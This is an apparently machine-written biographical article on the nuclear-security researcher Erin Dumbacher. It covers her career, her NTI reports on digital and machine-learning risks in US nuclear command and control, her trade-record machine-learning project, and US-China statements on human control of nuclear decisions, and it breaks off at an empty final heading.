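# Erin Dumbacher: Career and Work on Nuclear Security and Emerging Technology

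## How did Erin Dumbacher come to work on nuclear weapons policy?

Erin D. Dumbacher is an American researcher on nuclear weapons and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. She is the Stanton senior fellow in nuclear security and directs the programme on defence and national security. Much of her work concerns what happens when governments put new technology, including artificial intelligence, into the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry a president's orders to the forces. She became the first holder of the fellowship in June 2025, according to *CFR Welcomes New Stanton Nuclear Security Senior Fellow* (2025). Her directorship is listed in her speaker's biography for *Emerging Technologies and Escalation*, a CISSM talk at the University of Maryland.

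Erin Dumbacher came to nuclear weapons policy from business. Before 2017, she had worked mostly in market research and corporate strategy, first at a magazine publisher and then at a firm that advised executives.

### Huntsville, Washington and Tallinn

Dumbacher grew up in Huntsville, Alabama, a centre of NASA rocket engineering and Army missile defence. Her grandfather was on the original team behind the Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence battery, and her father spent most of his career at NASA as a propulsion engineer. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy* (2025), she recalled good science teaching. She also sensed early on that she was more curious about how US missile defences affected international politics, and the diplomacy around them, than about the engineering.

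Dumbacher earned her bachelor's degree at George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs, where she studied international affairs and politics and modern Central and Eastern European history, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Her focus was slightly unfashionable in the early 2000s, when many of her fellow students were looking at the Middle East and the war on terror, but she thought the Cold War had never really been resolved. She studied NATO expansion and was a visiting student at the Warsaw School of Economics and at the Free and Humboldt Universities in Berlin, according to *Erin Dumbacher*, her Nuclear Threat Initiative staff biography. Back in Washington, she interned through much of her degree for Congressman Cramer, who represented Huntsville, and helped with his work on space, missile defence and appropriations (the bills through which Congress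 allots money).

By the time she graduated in January 2007, Dumbacher had the interests and some of the experience of a national security specialist, but no obvious job to go into. The openings on Capitol Hill paid badly, and she saw few ways for a new graduate to get a full-time job at the State Department or elsewhere in government. A private employer would let her start doing research immediately.

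That employer was Atlantic Media, which published *The Atlantic*, *National Journal* and *Government Executive*. She ran surveys, focus groups and interviews, at first to find out what the "Information Age" meant for readers on Capitol Hill. People in politics were only starting to carry BlackBerries, and the company was trying to learn how to make money online. She later led the first in-house research division at Government Executive Media Group. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) dates her time at Atlantic Media to 2007–2012.

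In 2010, Dumbacher went to Tallinn as a Fulbright research fellow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) hiring notice, *Erin D. Dumbacher Joins NTI as Program Officer*, describes her topic as the role of information technology in Estonia's post-communist transition. NTI's later staff biography lists the fellowship under international and cyber security, which is closer to the work she was doing when it was written. She has said that during her stays in Europe, friends told her about grandmothers whom the Soviet authorities had sent to the gulag, some more than once.

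The order of events over the next few years is less clear. She worked at CEB (the Corporate Executive Board, now part of Gartner), where she became a director and studied automation, management methods and the global operations of financial firms. She also held positions on the Cyber and National Security team of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending. The last degree CFR lists for her is a master's from Johns Hopkins University, where she studied international economics and conflict management at the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS).

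Neither CFR nor NTI gives a date for Dumbacher's SAIS degree. She said in the interview that she went to graduate school "much later than most people", after a "mini career" in the private sector, and that she had arguably been more senior before it than in the job she took right after. When NTI hired her in 2017, it named CEB as her previous employer. She probably studied at SAIS some time after leaving Atlantic Media in 2012, but it is unclear whether she worked at CEB before the degree, after it or both.

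### A thesis on arms control for code

She went back to school because she wanted to work on policy full time. Having waited, she had already paid off much of her undergraduate debt and could study what interested her. She wrote her master's thesis on applying arms control models for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction to cyber issues. The topic combined the technology she had followed in business with the Cold War history she had studied as an undergraduate.

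In the interview, she gave the topic of the thesis but not its conclusions. The problem is an old one that would naturally interest someone with her background. In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan write that arms control can change the military incentives to use an offensive technology, limit the damage if it is used, and stabilize relations between adversaries. All of these would be welcome in cyber conflict, but the best-known nuclear treaties are a difficult model to follow because they work by counting things.

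In a hypothetical example, which is not Dumbacher's, two rival states agree to keep no more than 100 long-range missiles each and exchange lists of their bases. Satellites photograph the silos, and inspectors arrive at short notice to have one opened and look inside. A state that wants a secret 101st missile needs a factory, a transporter, a crew and somewhere to put it, and its rival may spot any of these. If the treaty requires a state to scrap a missile, inspectors can watch workers cut it up.

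Suppose the same two states agree to keep no more than 100 cyber weapons each, where a weapon is a program that exploits an unknown flaw in the software of the other's power grid. Inspectors who are shown 100 files learn almost nothing, because another could be hidden on a memory stick. It is also unclear what they should count, since a program that exploits two flaws might be one weapon or two. Watching the hosts delete a file doesn't prove that no copies remain. Worse, an inspector who reads the code learns what the flaw is and can have it repaired at home. The exploit may then be worthless within a week, whereas a missile still works after it is inspected.

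Specialists have made several of these points. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that verification is difficult because disclosing an exploit destroys its value. It also objects that code spreads in a way that fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, does not. It cites the "Shadow Brokers" release of US National Security Agency hacking tools as an example of how less capable attackers soon obtain such software once it escapes. Brown and Friedman, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, say that a nuclear weapons programme needs warehouse-sized buildings and thousands of scientists and engineers, while an advanced cyber warfare base could look much like a college dormitory from outside.

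Measures that do not depend on a count still carry over. The two states in the illustration can set up a hotline between their cyber commands, or warn each other before a large exercise so that nobody mistakes it for an attack. They can also promise not to attack each other's hospitals, although a victim may struggle to prove who broke the promise. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Agreements to Constrain Cyberconflict* reaches roughly the same conclusion. It rejects as unworkable any binding convention that relies on verification, restricting the technology or renouncing first use, but leaves room for confidence-building measures, which lower the chance of war by misunderstanding.

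Brown and Friedman note that supporters of a cyber convention prefer the treaties on chemical and biological weapons to missile treaties as a model. The biological convention bans weapons but permits peaceful work with the same organisms, and it has no inspectorate. It is therefore a closer match for software, but it also shows how little such a treaty can guarantee. Dumbacher's thesis covered "other weapons of mass destruction" as well as nuclear ones, so this comparison fell within its subject. According to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, the argument has gone on for more than a decade, and some experts think the fields are too different for either to offer lessons for the other. That seems too strong, because hotlines and advance notice do not obviously fail even though counting does. The Stimson study's preference for separate tools against specific threats, rather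 than one umbrella treaty, fits the illustration better.

### Why NTI hired her

NTI is a nonprofit that former senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded in 2001 to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In 2017 it needed somebody to manage its Nuclear Security Index, which Dumbacher described as ranking nuclear security conditions in 192 countries. "So they took a chance on me, frankly," she told CFR. Other candidates would have had far more nuclear experience. But the index was a large data project, and she had been running large research projects for years. She had also at least thought about arms control for her thesis.

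NTI's notice from the time supports her account. Page Stoutland, the vice president who ran its scientific and technical programme, welcomed her experience in cybersecurity and national security policy and her "extensive research studies", but did not mention nuclear expertise. Both she and Stoutland had reason to be gracious, but her earlier jobs support their accounts. Apart from her thesis, her closest documented contact with the nuclear field before 2017 was helping with a congressman's missile defence work as an intern.

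Dumbacher lost some seniority in the change. She compares careers to ladders, and says that people who switch ladders sometimes have to climb down a few rungs first. She joined NTI as a program officer, learned what she calls "a lot of nuclear jargon", and gradually moved from the index to cyber and emerging technology issues. She then went to In-Q-Tel, an investment organization with seed money from the US intelligence community, and after that to the Pentagon.

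| Dates | Post | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate years, to January 2007 | Intern | Office of Congressman Cramer |
| 2007–2012 | Corporate strategy and research management | Atlantic Media |
| 2010 | Fulbright research fellow | Tallinn, Estonia |
| Before 2017, exact dates unpublished | Cyber and National Security team | Office of Management and Budget |
| Before 2017, exact dates unpublished | Research leader and director | CEB |
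| From 2017 | Program officer, later senior program officer | NTI |
| Between NTI and 2024 | Director for strategic policy analysis | In-Q-Tel |
| 2024–2025 | CFR International Affairs Fellow, advising on force development | Department of Defense |
| Since June 2025 | Stanton Nuclear Security Senior Fellow; later also program director | CFR |

### How a warning reaches the president

Her later work centres on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders to forces. NC3 must deliver a president's order even during an attack and prevent any weapon from going off without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining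 and modernizing them to cost the Pentagon $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

Suppose Russia fires an intercontinental ballistic missile at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the launch, and ground radars pick up and track the missile. These sensors and the analysts who interpret their data make up the early warning system. The military combines the data to judge whether an attack is really under way. It wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, an approach officially called "dual phenomenology". The reason is that a reflection that triggers a false alarm in an infrared sensor should not show up on radar.

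If the warning appears credible, the president joins an emergency conference where the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, describe the attack and the possible responses. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly includes a book of prepared war plans. To order a strike, the president proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit" and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which directs the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. The president doesn't need anyone else's agreement to order a strike. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Advisers may question whether an order is lawful, and the Congressional Research Service thinks this is more likely to lead to consultation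 and a changed order than to a refusal.

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that detection, assessment and launch procedures leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

The hurry comes from an option called launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after an incoming attack is detected but before it lands. Waiting might allow the attack to destroy the missiles in their silos or the means of ordering them to fire. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US forces stand ready to launch at once, but that a president may instead "ride out" the attack and respond with the weapons that survive, though the country would suffer catastrophic damage in the meantime.

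Critics of launch on warning point out that the United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. A president who had acted on one of them within the 30 minutes would have started a nuclear war by mistake. Defenders reply that a president can always wait, that advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both a prompt and a delayed response strengthens deterrence. This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that a false warning will look ambiguous. A false warning might look perfectly clear if a fault or a deliberate intrusion in the software that combines satellite and radar data made it appear on both at once.

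## What did she produce at the Nuclear Threat Initiative?

Much of Dumbacher's work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) dealt with software of this kind and the risks of the Pentagon putting more of it into its nuclear forces. NTI carries out research and pilot projects, then tries to persuade governments, which control the weapons, to act on the results. Its co-chairs in those years were Sam Nunn and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary who was also its chief executive.

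Her first large project was the 2018 edition of the Nuclear Security Index, which compares how well countries guard bomb-making materials against theft and nuclear facilities against sabotage. Her Nuclear Threat Initiative biography credits her with leading the project, while her CFR staff biography, *Erin D. Dumbacher*, lists her as the index's author. Neither biography gives the number of countries. In an interview seven years later, she put it at 192, which may have been a loose way of saying "nearly everyone", since the United Nations has 193 members.

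### Counting the digital parts

In *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020) examined how much new digital technology the United States was adding to its nuclear forces and what risks came with it. The country upgraded those forces in the 1960s and the 1980s and is now doing so again. Some of the equipment was so old that any replacement was bound to be digital. For example, the system that carries launch orders to the forces recently ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used floppy disks until late 2019.

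Page Stoutland, who had welcomed her to NTI three years earlier, is a chemist who had spent ten years at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Jill Hruby and James Gosler, two members of NTI's scientific advisory group, served as special consultants throughout. Dumbacher and Stoutland used only unclassified sources. They reviewed budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021 from the Air Force, Navy, Space Force and National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads. For each programme, they recorded any planned digital or automated systems and their stage of development. They and their colleagues also interviewed 17 experts on defence, cybersecurity and nuclear technology in the spring and summer of 2020.

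| Service or department | Programmes in the sample | With new digital components | With automation or machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 25 | 23 | 4 |
| Space Force | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Navy | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Department of Energy | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 41 (89%) | 11 (24%) |

These figures are only a rough guide because they count every programme equally, whether it gives a bomber new monitors or rebuilds the ground stations for early warning satellites. The last column also combines machine learning with much simpler automation, so the share of programmes that planned to use machine learning was probably well below a quarter.

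The paper cautions that the budget data did not list many command and control systems as separate programmes. This gap matters because an error in those systems could reach a president. The count also does not show how well the new parts are protected. At least four programmes described no cybersecurity measures of their own in public documents and relied on department-wide ones, which may or may not be adequate. The count does support the more modest point that digital technology was going into almost every part of the arsenal.

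### From power switches to early warning

The simplest of the individual cases is a power switch for the silo-based Minuteman III missiles. The missiles had been switching between main and backup power when they shouldn't, which was wearing out the equipment, so the Air Force planned an automated unit to fix the problem. Dumbacher and Stoutland considered the unit low-risk because a failure might strain the equipment but would not affect the launch controls.

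Strategic Command's planning network is closer to the decision. Part of it produces targeting recommendations and displays the likely effects of nuclear and conventional strikes. The military had also sought software to draft "courses of action" automatically, but it never awarded the contracts and had postponed the work by 2020.

The paper placed early warning among the riskiest uses. New infrared satellites would send their data to a ground system called FORGE, which would use machine learning to process it quickly and handle more kinds of data than the old system could. Supporters expected this to give the president more time to decide, which would be a real benefit because a president may have less than ten minutes.

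The authors accepted that machine learning could make warnings more reliable overall, but they worried about how it fails. A small change in the input can produce a wrong answer, and a system that works well in one setting may not work in another. An adversary can feed it data designed to fool it, a form of spoofing. Engineers often can't tell why it reached a particular result. The authors singled out "a false alarm, coupled with an inability to understand why it occurred" as potentially catastrophic.

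Suppose the software reports 40 launches from a Russian missile field and the duty officer asks why. If engineers had written the rules by hand, somebody might find that sunlight reflected off clouds had crossed a brightness threshold and triggered the alarm. With a trained model, there may be no way to trace the cause, at least within ten minutes. The officer can still check the radars, but the Pentagon was designing FORGE to take in data from other sensors, and if it also interpreted the radar data, that check would no longer be independent.

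Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before adopting AI. Dumbacher and Stoutland nevertheless found limited roles for machine learning in the budget requests for those systems. Their finding is consistent with Shanahan's remark if he meant launch decisions, but the remark did not guarantee that machine learning would stay out of the wider network.

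Much of the report is about more ordinary problems. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described tests that had exposed serious cyber vulnerabilities in weapons their managers thought were secure. The report compares the usual response, patching each flaw as it appears, to a game of whack-a-mole. Bought-in parts were another weakness. A problem with an electrical component, possibly a $5 capacitor, delayed the B61-12 bomb by almost two years and added up to $700 million to its cost.

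They also discussed "entanglement", the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems. Nearly half the programmes they reviewed would support both kinds of weapon. If an enemy attacked a shared satellite to disrupt a conventional war, Washington might mistake this for an attempt to blind its nuclear forces.

### What the report recommended

Dumbacher and Stoutland wanted the Pentagon and the Energy Department to treat digital security and reliability as seriously as cost, schedule and performance. A system would have to meet minimum standards at every stage of development, and outside testers would check it before it went into service. A system that fell short might have to be delayed. The standards would cover intrusion, loss of access in a crisis, corrupted data, results that can't be explained, and problems connecting new parts to old ones.

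They also asked for tests designed for digital systems in nuclear forces. Ordinary acceptance tests check whether a product does what the contract requires. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had argued that tests of AI should go beyond expected conditions and look for surprising failures. This is sensible but hard to do for early warning, because training data has to resemble real conditions and nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers would have to rely on test launches and simulations, without being sure that a real attack would look similar.

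The study's final recommendation was to reconsider nuclear policy as the technology changed, including when a person should check a machine's reading of raw radar data. Some interviewees wanted to take missiles off high alert or scrap the land-based ones. Others thought land-based missiles were worth keeping as a hedge because they might be less exposed to cyberattack than submarines or bombers. The study endorsed neither view. It also left the minimum standards for the administration and Congress to agree on, which is understandable without classified data, but setting those standards was the hardest part.

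All of this describes plans as they stood in 2020. The report projected that the replacement for Minuteman, since named Sentinel, would begin entering service in 2028 and the new submarines in 2031. In 2026 the modernization is still under way, and the budget office's forecast for command and control alone runs to 2034. The report counted more than 150 command and control systems, while the more recent congressional estimate gives 250. The two may define a system differently, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the network has grown. The report's main concern is still current. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* includes a 2026 commentary on the use of AI in nuclear systems, which argues that integration has begun without the necessary safeguards.

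### No sign of a "dead hand"

In March 2021 Dumbacher presented the findings to a wider audience in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about defence. Its contributors had been arguing over whether the United States needed a "dead hand", an automated system that could launch nuclear weapons without human control. Dumbacher (2021) reported in *U.S. Nuclear Modernization* that NTI's research had found no current plans for one.

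This is reassuring, though one would not expect public budget documents to reveal a secret launch system. The stronger evidence is that US practice requires the president to approve a launch, and that the Pentagon's own AI principles keep people responsible for what its systems do. Dumbacher still saw a risk without a dead hand, because machine learning was going to help analyse warnings, and a president could follow every procedure correctly after receiving a bad warning. She returned to this problem in 2025.

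The article is more pointed about timing than the report. Dumbacher counted 21 programmes that were already in the later phases of research and development, where security is harder to add. She was also a little less precise about the headline figure, writing that almost 90 percent of "weapons systems" would gain digital components. The study had counted programmes, and a single aircraft can have several.

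### Looking for nuclear buyers in shipping records

Dumbacher was more enthusiastic about machine learning when it helped analysts search trade records. NTI spent two years on a pilot project with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a nonprofit that uses data to investigate conflict and illicit trade. In *Signals in the Noise*, Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021) asked whether public shipping records could expose front companies buying equipment for a nuclear weapons programme.

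CFR describes her as the staff lead for the experiment, presumably on NTI's side. NTI supplied the nuclear expertise, and C4ADS handled data management, engineering and analysis. Jason Arterburn, who ran the counterproliferation programme at C4ADS, was the first author. The acknowledgments also list Arjun Rohlfing-Das, Max Kearns, Georgia Channing, Patrick Baine and Jack Margolin. Dumbacher therefore deserves credit for helping to lead the project and write it up, but probably not for building the models.

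Customs categories are too broad to pick out nuclear equipment reliably, so the analysts looked at who traded with whom. They started with companies in one country that governments had already linked to nuclear procurement, then found every foreign supplier that had shipped goods to them. Finally, they looked for other companies in the original country that bought from the same suppliers.

C4ADS had used this method in an earlier study of Pakistan. It started with 55 known companies and organizations, examined about 36,000 shipments, and identified 3,080 more companies and organizations of possible concern. The US Commerce Department later put at least six of the 3,080 on its Entity List, which restricts exports to those named. Many innocent firms buy from the same suppliers as a weapons programme, so someone still has to decide which companies to examine more closely.

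The pilot used machine learning for two parts of this work. The easier part was recognizing a known company under a different name. "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." might appear as "Big Tech Electric", and a search for the full name would miss it. The team trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, to match companies by their addresses, goods and trading partners as well as their names. The team had confirmed examples of suspect companies but no list of companies known to be innocent, so it used a training method that can work with unlabelled records.

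This model found 12,000 additional shipments, doubled the number of flagged shipments by known companies and saved analysts 200 hours. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, it flagged 46, which analysts checked in about an hour, finding two false positives. The model was little help in finding companies that nobody already suspected. The report's summary and NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds* both describe a doubling of high-risk companies or entities, but the detailed results are about shipments.

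The team used an autoencoder to look for new companies. This type of model compresses each record and then reconstructs it. The engineers trained it on shipments that did not involve companies with reported links to the country's weapons programme. It learned to reconstruct ordinary trade accurately and made larger errors on records unlike its training data. The analysts then ran all the data through the model and examined shipments whose errors were about as large as those for known high-risk shipments.

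The model processed 4.3 million rows and produced 50 leads. One was a company about half an hour from a research laboratory and enrichment facility. It had received lathes, heat exchangers and measuring devices, some types of which are subject to export controls. The analysts found no trace of its business online or in company registers. The manual method had missed the company because it had no recorded trade with any known suspect. The Commerce Department later acted against two of its foreign suppliers.

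Before the project ended, the Commerce Department added to the Entity List at least four companies that the autoencoder had flagged. Four out of 50 is a much higher rate than six out of 3,080, but the comparison is rough because analysts had not yet narrowed down the Pakistan total. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the other 46 leads were innocent or how many guilty companies the model missed. The training data would have included undiscovered front companies as examples of normal trade, so the model might have learned to overlook similar ones.

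Arterburn and colleagues give a total of "at least ten" listed entities for the whole project, which probably combines these four with the six from Pakistan. NTI's press release changes this minimum to a maximum, "as many as ten". Arterburn and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that proliferators may one day find it impossible to evade detection. They acknowledge that governments could restrict access to trade records or leave out the useful details.

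The project is consistent with her warnings about early warning systems. An analyst who gets a mistaken lead about a lathe importer loses some time but can check other records, whereas there are only a few minutes to find the error in a mistaken warning of a missile attack.

### Russia, and an article with Lynn Rusten

Dumbacher was also the staff lead for a US-Russia Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks on security between experts from the two countries. CFR mentions the dialogue without giving dates, participants or results, so it shows she has experience but not that she achieved anything in particular.

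In 2022 she published "Nuclear Weapons Must Be Safe from Cyber Threats" in *The National Interest* with Lynn Rusten, who ran NTI's Global Nuclear Policy Program and had advised on policy for the 2020 report. According to NTI, the article again drew attention to the cyber risks in nuclear weapons and their modernization. By then Congress had ordered a broader examination of the same systems.

### Did her report lead to the failsafe review?

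CFR states that the 2020 report "led to" a legal requirement for a failsafe review of US nuclear weapons, which is a government examination of the safeguards against unauthorized, mistaken or accidental use. Typical safeguards include coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one person can launch or detonate one.

The requirement is Section 1644 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), which became law on December 27, 2021, about 13 months after the report came out. The main passage, quoted in Andreasen's *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024), directs the defense secretary to arrange an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, conducted much like one that reported in 1992.

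That earlier review matters for judging CFR's claim. Nunn, then a senator, urged the administration to hold it, and former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired it. It led to more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorized or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. According to NTI's *Summary of the Final Report* (2026), it took place when the threat of a massive surprise attack had "virtually disappeared". Nunn wanted another for a more dangerous period. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* dates his campaign with Moniz to early 2020, months before Dumbacher and Stoutland published anything on modernization. Nunn and Moniz made their case in *The Washington Post* in November 2021, and according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the organization worked with Congress on the mandate.

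The report never recommended a failsafe review. It came closest when it called for independent tests of new systems and cited an advisory board's proposal to assess the deterrent against a top-level cyber threat. NTI does not mention the report in its fact sheet on the review or in the long reading list that accompanies its later account. If the report had been the main cause of the review, NTI would have had good reason to say so.

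On the available evidence, the report probably helped a campaign that Nunn and Moniz had already begun, but "led to" gives it too much credit. NTI argued for the review partly on the grounds that cyber threats were creating new risks for nuclear systems, and Dumbacher and Stoutland had just given it a detailed public study of those risks. Congressional staff may well have read the report. A committee document citing it, or an account from someone who drafted Section 1644, would make CFR's version much stronger.

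The Biden administration committed to the review in October 2022. NTI reports that the review was finished in 2024 and that Congress was briefed, but does not say what the review recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it. Even if Dumbacher's work helped bring about the review, there is no public evidence that it made the weapons safer.

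## What has she done at In-Q-Tel, the Pentagon and the Council on Foreign Relations?

After leaving NTI, Dumbacher spent what she calls "a short while" at In-Q-Tel, but neither she nor CFR gives the dates. In 2024, the year the failsafe review ended, she went to work at the Pentagon, where she advised on the department's budgets. She had pieced together its nuclear plans from public budget requests for her NTI report.

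### Minerals and power lines at In-Q-Tel

In-Q-Tel invests in technology companies whose products might help US intelligence agencies or the wider national security community. Dumbacher explained in her Council on Foreign Relations interview that In-Q-Tel exists because much of the technology that matters for security now comes from commercial firms instead of government laboratories.

As director for strategic policy analysis at In-Q-Tel, she helped set up what she called a "policy translation mechanism". In-Q-Tel's investors could see how far a technology had developed, but officials working on a policy problem often didn't know that it existed, or that an adversary could buy it too. Her job was to pass on what the investors knew in a form that officials could use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, she covered space, cyber and energy companies.

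She has described two projects. One was a long report on critical minerals, the raw materials that industry and the military need and may struggle to obtain. China's share of the market had grown over several decades, leaving a gap in US production and reprocessing, and she examined what this meant for national security. The other project was about electricity transmission. A wind farm is of little use to a city 500 miles away unless a line with spare capacity connects them. If the lines are missing, she asked, "what's the point in some of those investments?"

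Neither subject has much to do with nuclear weapons, but her work on both resembled her NTI work in one way. She was looking for a weak point in a large system that its buyers had mostly considered one purchase at a time.

### A year inside the Pentagon

Dumbacher went to the Pentagon through CFR's International Affairs Fellowship, which she held from 2024 to 2025. She was not a CFR employee during the fellowship, and described herself as "essentially free labor to the government". Applicants propose where in government they might serve. Dumbacher had several offices to choose from and picked a new one for force development and emerging capabilities, under the department's top policy official.

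Force development means deciding what weapons and equipment the military should have some years from now. Suppose the Space Force wants $2 billion for satellites that resist jamming, and the Navy wants the same $2 billion for a missile. Each service can show that its programme is useful. An adviser compares how much each would help in the conflicts the country is preparing for, and recommends which to fund, delay or cut, but doesn't make the decision. Congress may also reject whatever the department proposes.

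Dumbacher was the office's principal adviser of this kind for nuclear weapons, space and "non-kinetic" capabilities, which disable an enemy's equipment without physically striking it, for example by jamming or cyberattack. She wrote and coordinated parts of the Defense Planning Guidance, in which the secretary's office tells the services what to prioritize in their budgets. She also worked on threats to satellites, which early warning depends on.

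The department awarded her the Office of the Secretary of Defense Medal for Exceptional Public Service. The medal is good evidence that her superiors valued her work that year, but it doesn't show which part of the work earned it.

### Did she draft the Biden-Xi commitment?

CFR credits her with "drafting the Joe Biden-Xi Jinping commitment" on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons. After the two presidents met in Lima on November 16, 2024, the White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account of the meeting included a matching sentence.

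In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discussed the origins of this policy. Vaddi had been senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, and McGuire had worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and on technology at the White House. McGuire traced the idea to the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. When he proposed in mid-2021 that the United States adopt such a policy, Pentagon officials found it odd. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included it anyway, partly, he thought, because those officials had "bigger fish to fry". Britain and France adopted versions later that year. The United States then spent about two years seeking something similar from China.

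The policy and the effort to win over China both existed before Dumbacher's fellowship began, so she can't have originated the commitment, and CFR doesn't say that she did. She could still have written the text. Her office dealt with new technology and she was its adviser on nuclear weapons, so she was an obvious person to ask for a draft.

However, there is no independent evidence for this. The biography for her CISSM talk makes the same claim in almost the same words, so it is hardly a second source. CFR's announcement of her appointment in June 2025 mentions the planning guidance, the satellite work and the medal, but not the commitment. Vaddi and McGuire do not name her when they describe the commitment's origins. These omissions are only weak evidence against her claim, since presidents get credit for many sentences that junior and temporary officials write. Most likely she wrote a draft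 that other officials, and then Chinese diplomats, reviewed. A colleague from the negotiations could settle the matter, and McGuire, who has since written with her at CFR, might be able to.

### What the sentence covers

The 2024 commitment is narrower than the US policy it grew out of. In the 2022 review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use, which includes early warning and the orders that follow the decision. The 2024 commitment covers only the decision itself.

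Suppose software misreads satellite data and reports an attack, no analyst checks it, and the president orders a launch eight minutes later. Both governments could say they had kept the 2024 commitment, because a human made the decision. The same events would break the 2022 policy, because no human was in the loop when the software produced the warning.

The 2024 sentence also doesn't define human control, and it gives neither country a way to check on the other. Vaddi said he wouldn't call it an agreement, though he thought getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts was a win by the standards of US-China arms control. That seems right, since China rarely says anything about nuclear policy at American request, and officials now have a text to build on. But the sentence adds little protection against the failure Dumbacher had written about at NTI.

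| Date | Who made the commitment | What it reserves for people | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision to begin or end nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's account of the Lima meeting |
| November 2026 | United States and China, according to Scott Bessent | Involvement in any major military operation | A television interview |

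### Where it stands after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi have met twice this autumn without publishing anything more specific. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but had no entry for AI and nuclear weapons. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

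Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would be a major military operation.

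If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is broader than the one from 2024 because it extends to conventional war. It is also looser, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is "involved", but it is doubtful that they are in control. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but this is a general principle, not a rule for armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

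The 2024 sentence is still the two countries' clearest written statement on nuclear weapons. Turning it into something that either could check would be very hard. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why a Trump-Xi Nuclear Breakthrough at APEC Is Unlikely*, Eleanor Atkins and Gerald Brown explain that China relies on secrecy to protect a comparatively small arsenal of about 600 warheads. An attacker who doesn't know how many warheads there are, or where they are, can't be sure of destroying them all. China won't disclose how many missiles it has, so it is unlikely to let foreigners examine the software that commands them.

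### The Stanton post

In June 2025, Dumbacher took up a post at CFR funded by a foundation that Frank Stanton set up. Stanton was president of the broadcaster CBS from 1946 to 1971. In 1954, Eisenhower appointed him to a committee that drew up the first comprehensive plan for the country's survival after a nuclear attack. He was responsible for working out how the government would communicate with the nation and the world after an attack, a civilian problem related to the one Dumbacher studies.

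Dumbacher's post is a senior position with a permanent endowment, and she still holds it alongside her programme directorship. It is easy to confuse with the Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowships, which CFR awards to young scholars for a year at a time. Atkins holds one now.

The Council on Foreign Relations archive of her work lists 51 items, including articles for *Foreign Affairs*, *War on the Rocks*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the *Washington Examiner* and *The New York Times*, and a joint commentary with McGuire, CFR president Michael Froman and three other colleagues. Some of this work is about AI. Her two most substantial CFR pieces on other subjects cover nuclear testing and the end of the last US-Russian nuclear treaty.

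### After New START

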